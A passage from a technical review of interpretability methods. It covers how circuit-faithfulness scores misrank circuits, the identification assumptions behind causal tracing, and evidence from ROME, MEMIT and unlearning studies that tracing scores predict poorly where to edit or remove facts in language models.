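To test the explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the search methods. The two circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in $Q$, and the score ranked them in the wrong order on both the validation and the test prompts. They then restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model, leaving the circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, each covering 5% to 80% of the available groups. A selection counted as a success only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

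They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that the score had misranked under resampling. Restoring about 5% of the groups was enough in 60 pairs. This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher, and that using values from real prompts doesn't prevent distortion.

This result is weaker evidence that distortion is the main cause of misranking. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some rankings would probably reverse by chance, especially between similar circuits, although the second set of prompts partly guards against this. It would be useful to compare how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may also supply information the circuit can't compute, so they don't propose restoration as a better measure of faithfulness.

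### What the held-out score measures

$Q$ is also limited because it depends on an intervention. A circuit can't produce an answer without some values for the rest of the model, and $Q$ takes them from other prompts. When $F$ uses zeros and $Q$ uses resampling, a reversal may mean only that the circuit has a different task under each ablation, as Miller and colleagues argued. The 53.4% for Greater-Than therefore measures disagreement between the two tests. Treating it as the error rate of $F$ assumes that resampling is the more reliable test.

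Even when both scores use resampling, they use different prompts and reward different things. Suppose the model always gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. Circuit X gives the answer 0.6 and the alternative 0.4 on every prompt. Circuit Y matches the model exactly on 95% of prompts, but on the rest it gives the answer 0.4 and the alternative 0.6.

| Circuit | Average KL divergence | Answers that match the model |
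|---|---|---|
| X | 0.226 | 100% |
| Y | 0.028 | 95% |

Y scores better on KL divergence and X on answer agreement, so Geng and colleagues would call this a misranking. But Y is arguably the better account of the model, since it reproduces the probabilities exactly on nearly every prompt. They acknowledge that $Q$ establishes a failure relative to behaviour and doesn't show which circuit is the real mechanism. Matching behaviour can be a poor guide to the real mechanism, as the published documentation circuit illustrates. It matches only 34% of the model's answers by this measure, and many of the discovered circuits do slightly better.

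The comparisons with InterpBench's specified circuits largely avoid this objection. They suggest that KL faithfulness under resampling is a reasonable guide when circuits differ substantially, and that scores under zero ablation can be badly misleading.

### Identification assumptions

An intervention score can measure the modified model exactly and still be consistent with several conclusions about the unmodified one. Drawing one of those conclusions requires identification assumptions, which are the conditions that rule out the others.

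For example, the 47% recovered by restoring one hidden state in GPT-2 XL is a result of that experiment, and reporting it requires no assumption about how the model ordinarily works. Concluding that 47% of the model's recall passes through that state requires assuming that the noise removes only the relevant information, that the noisy states nearby don't interfere with the restored one, and that contributions from different sites add up, which they don't in GPT-2 XL.

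Different claims need different assumptions, and most of the assumptions suggest a check.

| Claim | Assumption it needs | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The site can control the answer | The result extends beyond the tested prompts | Repeat the intervention on new facts and phrasings |
| The model ordinarily uses the site | The intervention doesn't create the route it measures | Measure what the site contributes without an intervention, and repeat the search with random weights |
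| This circuit is the better of two | The replacement values don't favour one of them | Compare the ranking under several kinds of ablation |
| This circuit is the only mechanism | No other circuit passes the same tests | Search for rivals that share few components with it |

Some of these checks can refute an assumption but can't prove it. If a search finds no rival circuits, for example, a better search might still find one. A paper can still state which assumption its conclusion depends on, so that readers know what evidence would overturn it. An equally successful intervention on an MLP with random weights, for instance, would overturn the claim that a particular MLP supplies "Paris".

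## Whether the scores predict where to edit a fact

Changing a model's weights seems to test the storage hypothesis more directly than restoring activations does. If particular middle-layer MLPs store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, rewriting their weights should be the best way to make the model answer "Paris" instead. Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to run this test, and they took its success as confirmation of the tracing results.

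### How ROME edits a fact

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the activity of the MLP's hidden neurons, and the value is the MLP's output. An edit at a chosen layer has three steps.

1. Find the subject's key, $k_*$. The experimenter puts "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, records the hidden neurons at the last subject token each time, and averages the results.
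2. Find a value, $v_*$, that produces the new answer. Gradient descent searches for an MLP output at that token that makes the rest of the model, with its weights unchanged, answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the subject otherwise stays the same.
3. Change $W$ so that the key returns the new value.

The last step has an exact formula:

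$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to change the outputs for those keys as little as possible. The edit has rank one because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

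A two-neuron example shows how the edit affects other subjects. Suppose $W$ returns every key unchanged, $C$ is the identity matrix, and the experimenter wants the key (1, 1) to return (3, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 0), a similar subject | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, −1), an unrelated subject | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

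The similar subject receives half of the change, and the unrelated one receives none. A good edit should therefore produce the new answer, even when someone rephrases the prompt, and leave similar subjects unchanged.

Meng and colleagues tested edits with CounterFact, a dataset they built of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. On 7,500 of them, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the false answer a higher probability than the true one every time on the original prompt and 96.4% of the time on rephrased prompts. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer still had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded every time on the original prompt, but it reduced the score for neighbouring subjects to 40.4%.

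Meng and colleagues edited facts at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalised best to new phrasings at layer 18. The averaged causal traces had peaked at the same token, with an MLP window centred on layer 17, so they concluded that the MLPs at the early site store the facts.

Their own hypothesis weakens this argument. They had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit at layer 18 should succeed whether or not the original fact was stored there. The agreement is also between two averages, which can agree even if the trace of an individual fact does not predict where that fact is easiest to edit.

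### Tracing scores and edit success in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) and 652 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly. Researchers usually edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but the traces of many of these facts peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. The rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability an edit achieves:

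$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. The researchers compared this score with the faithfulness of the MLP outputs around the edited layer, restored five layers at a time.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing score and edit success. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with higher scores at a layer should be easier to edit there.

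Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score across all facts and layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing score alone explained 1.6%. A regression with both explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

The 94.7% overstates how much the choice of layer matters in practice. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the other eight layers hardly differ. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a total variance of about 0.10. If eight layers scored 0.98 and the last scored 0, the variance between layers would be $\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{8}{9} \times 0.98^2$, or 0.095, which is nearly all of the variance attributed to the layer. The last layer would fail because ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject, and no attention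 module remains after that layer to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

### Near-perfect edits and other scores

One objection is that a correlation near zero is unsurprising if almost every edit succeeds, because that leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues reduced this variation by tuning each editing method for high rewrite scores, up to a limit of 99%.

The layer leaves 5.3% of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that, or about 2%. This is a fairer figure than 0.1%, but it is still tiny. A score with more variation provides a better test, and Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with several such scores. The table gives the percentage of variance explained for ROME edits.

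| Measure of edit success | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Same score on rephrased prompts | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Absence of change for neighbouring subjects | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three | 62.0 | 62.9 |

On rephrased prompts, the layer leaves 72% of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounts for only about 3% of it. The ceiling on the rewrite score therefore doesn't explain why tracing predicts so little. Even this small gain doesn't show that high tracing scores go with better edits, because the regression would also improve if they went with worse ones. For the average of the three scores, the relationship was somewhat negative at most layers.

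The result also held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, with wider tracing windows, and with tracing scores taken only at the last subject token. For the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where the choice of layer should matter most, Hase and colleagues found that tracing added 0.2 points. The correlation with edit success was again close to zero when they replaced restoration with a removal effect, by setting MLP outputs at the subject to zero in a clean run, so the failure isn't specific to faithfulness.

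Noise in the tracing scores could still make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Benz and colleagues found that rephrasing a fact can move the peak in its tracing scores by eight layers, and a score that changes this much between phrasings can't predict anything very accurately. Measuring how well tracing scores agree across phrasings would show how strong a correlation is possible.

### Four other editing problems

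Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task to compare with tracing, which measures the recovery of a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing problems, some much closer to tracing. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the correct answer is "Spain". They edited with ROME, with MEMIT (its successor, which spreads an edit over several layers), and with fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move. The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score explained for ROME and for fine-tuning five adjacent layers. Tracing also restored five layers.

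| Problem | Aim of the edit | ROME, layer alone | ROME, with tracing | Fine-tuning, layer alone | Fine-tuning, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard task) | Raise a false answer, "Sweden" | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing Reversal | Raise the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact Erasure | Lower "Spain" | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
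| Fact Amplification | Raise "Spain" further | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact Forcing | Raise "Spain" when the subject is noisy | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

Causal tracing was almost no help in erasing facts. This is the most surprising result, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help someone delete it.

Tracing helped noticeably only on Fact Forcing, which has the same noisy input and the same target as causal tracing. With fine-tuning, it added 3.2 points, or about 9% of the variance that the layer left unexplained. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noise, because changing the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference in the other problems. A tracing score may therefore partly reflect how the model handles a noisy subject, which would fit Zhang and Nanda's finding that the peaks shrink under a different kind of corruption. But with ROME,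 tracing added almost nothing on the same problem, so matching the input isn't enough to make tracing helpful.

### Layers and token positions

The negative result is about choosing layers. Hase and colleagues say tracing did help reveal the role of early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than others. They add that this evidence also comes from averages, and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger.

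*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* supports the result for token position in a different kind of model. It adapts MEMIT to LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens, and edits 500 facts in a batch at each of four positions. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where the traces also peak. They were still fairly effective at the first subject token but much weaker after the subject. This result is informative because attention in these models runs in both directions, so information about the subject could in principle collect anywhere in the prompt.

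Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers and worked best in the early to middle ones, which overlapped with but did not exactly match the region identified by causal tracing. The study therefore chose which layers to edit by measuring edit success directly.

It also shows that an edit can fail for reasons unrelated to location, so a failed edit is weak evidence that the experimenter chose the wrong place. With one-token answers, the diffusion models were about as easy to edit as comparable left-to-right models. With longer answers, edit success fell much more sharply in the diffusion models, though the location was the same. The method had optimised each edit with the whole answer masked, but during generation the model also processes partly filled-in answers, such as "Inter" followed by a mask when the new answer is "Inter Miami". Including these partial answers in the optimisation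 restored much of the performance.

### Why an edit can work where the trace is weak

Hase and colleagues' main explanation is that tracing estimates where the model carries information about the answer as it processes a prompt, while editing depends on where a change of weights can best alter the answer. These places can differ, just as blocking a road far from a factory can stop its deliveries. On this view, the tracing result can be correct and still be useless for choosing an edit layer, and a successful edit doesn't support the claim that the model stored the fact there.

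They also suggest how an edit could work at the wrong layer. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what others contribute. Suppose the MLPs in layers 16 to 20 each add one unit of support for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds eight units for "Paris" will outweigh their five, although layer 6 never held the original fact. ROME tends to find a $v_*$ strong enough to outweigh the later layers because it searches with those layers running and continues until the model outputs the new answer.

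Hase and colleagues call this a hypothesis and point out a difficulty. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters. They cite Zhao and colleagues (2021), who studied transformers with reordered layers, as evidence that arbitrary reordering does great damage. Meng and colleagues had cited the same paper for nearly the opposite claim, that layers can be swapped with little effect. Both could be right if swapping neighbouring layers is harmless but moving layers a long way isn't. An edit could then stand in for nearby layers more easily than for distant ones.

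Makelov and colleagues proposed a related explanation, dormant pathways, after finding directions in an MLP that can change the model's answer even though the MLP doesn't normally supply that answer. A rank-one edit can make any change to an MLP's output for one subject, by setting $v_*$ to the old output plus the change. So if replacing activity along a dormant direction makes the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris", a rank-one edit to the same MLP can do so too. Such an edit could succeed even if the MLP had never stored the fact.

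These explanations are compatible, and evidence about how edits take effect doesn't yet distinguish between them. *The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful and failed edits and finds that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to promoting the new answer. That would happen if attention copied an overriding signal from the subject to the end of the prompt, but also if the edited MLP had been the fact's source.

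### Removing a fact

If an edit only overrides a fact, the original answer should still be somewhere in the model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for it in two Gemma models and one Llama model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after fine-tuning only selected components. In their main task, the models had to learn a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while keeping their other knowledge.

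Guo and colleagues used causal tracing and attribution patching to select components with a large effect on the answer. As a third method, they looked for "fact lookup" MLPs, which add information about the athlete before later components extract the answer. To find them, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this, so they first identified the components that write the answer to the output, then chose the MLPs with the largest effect through those components. The CounterFact method resembles the severed-MLP experiment more than an ordinary trace, because it measures an effect along a particular route.

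For facts about athletes, editing the lookup MLPs worked much better than editing the components chosen by tracing. When the researchers asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question instead of the original sentence, models edited in the lookup MLPs gave the new answer over 40% more often than the other edited models. Editing components chosen by their effect on the output, as tracing does, often worked no better than fine-tuning the entire model.

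The researchers then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Some of the 63% could come from guessing, since there are only three sports. Probes gave more direct evidence, recovering the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at traced components. Those edits had evidently changed how the model outputs the fact more than what it looks up.

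Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but not about localisation in general. Their evidence is fairly convincing because the lookup layers did best even when the baselines included random MLPs and all MLPs. But the advantage depends on the task. Most choices of components worked about equally well for changing the sport of every basketball player at once. The relearning test was informative only for the athletes, because no edited model recovered the facts on CounterFact.

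Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, they conclude from controlled unlearning experiments that finding and modifying particular parameters doesn't reliably remove unwanted knowledge. The two conclusions can both hold if most ways of choosing parameters fail and a few succeed. In that case, anyone proposing a new way needs to compare it with modifying random parameters and with modifying the whole model.

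### Facts planted in a known place

Nobody knows where the ordinary models in these experiments store facts. The weak link between tracing and editing could mean that tracing finds the wrong place, or that the right place isn't the best one to edit. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning, avoids this uncertainty by fixing which parameters will hold the knowledge before training the model on the data.

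To separate the two possibilities, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) inserts invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of parameters. It compares unlearning in the model's original weights with unlearning in LoRA matrices, which are small additions to those weights. A locator that had no access to unlearning results ranked true storage sites above false ones 98% of the time and was right for 17 of 18 matched pairs.

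Knowing where a fact was stored didn't help to choose the intervention. Changing the LoRA matrices worked better for 35 of the 36 facts tested, while the storage site matched the better intervention for 17. That second figure adds little, because if half the facts were in each place, as the matched pairs suggest, a 35-to-1 split allows only 17 or 19 matches. The important result is that the same intervention nearly always worked better, wherever the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues similarly found that a good default layer worked for facts whose traces peaked elsewhere. An inaccurate locator could explain their result but not this one, because the storage site was known. The evidence is still limited to artificial facts, one model and one unlearning method, and facts learned in ordinary training may be harder to separate from the weights around them.

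### How later editors choose a location

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) concludes from Hase and colleagues' result that the computationally intensive tracing step is "hard to justify on its own terms". Many researchers still use tracing, including to edit facts in Gemma-2-2B (*Circuit-Diff*, 2026), to edit base and instruction-tuned versions of three language models (*Moir*, 2026), and to correct the diagnoses of models that classify medical images (*X-Edit*, 2026). Yang et al. (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, instead compare tuning locations by how well the resulting edits work.

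| Source | How it chooses the location |
|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | A middle layer suggested by the average trace |
| *Circuit-Diff* | Layers 3 to 10, where severing MLPs and severing attention differ most, alongside a test of eight candidate ranges |
| *Moir* | The seven adjacent layers with the largest summed indirect effect in each model |
| *X-Edit* | The layers with the highest indirect effect for each misdiagnosed image |
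| Guo and colleagues | MLPs that look up the fact, found with probes or by patching particular routes |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Direct measurement of edit success across layers |
| Yang et al. | Systematic comparison of tuning locations |

*Moir* relies on an average trace for each model, and Hase and colleagues' results don't rule out that such an average can identify a reasonable range of layers. *X-Edit* relies on the trace of each individual example, an approach that failed in GPT-J. That result may not apply to *X-Edit*'s models, which process images, but good edits alone wouldn't show that tracing contributed to them.

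Yang et al. also show that the editing procedure strongly affects the results. Earlier comparisons had usually fine-tuned a model on one fact until it memorised it and then moved to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang et al. instead cycle through all the facts repeatedly, as is standard in fine-tuning, and edit at a well-chosen location. They report that this outperforms the leading editing methods by large margins and remains effective through 100,000 edits and in models with up to 72 billion parameters. ROME's large advantage over fine-tuning in 2022 may therefore have come partly from how researchers fine-tuned, which makes it weaker support for the storage hypothesis than it seemed.

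*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares locations for editing Gemma3, a model that handles images as well as text. On one of its two generalisation scores, layers chosen by tracing reached 75.0, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers and 76.3 for layers that a faster method selected for each input. On the other, tracing scored 93.3, the last three layers 93.1 and the faster method 91.1. The gains from tracing are small, and the last layers are a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did at the end of GPT-J. A fixed range of middle layers would be a stronger baseline and a better test of whether tracing helps choose where to edit.
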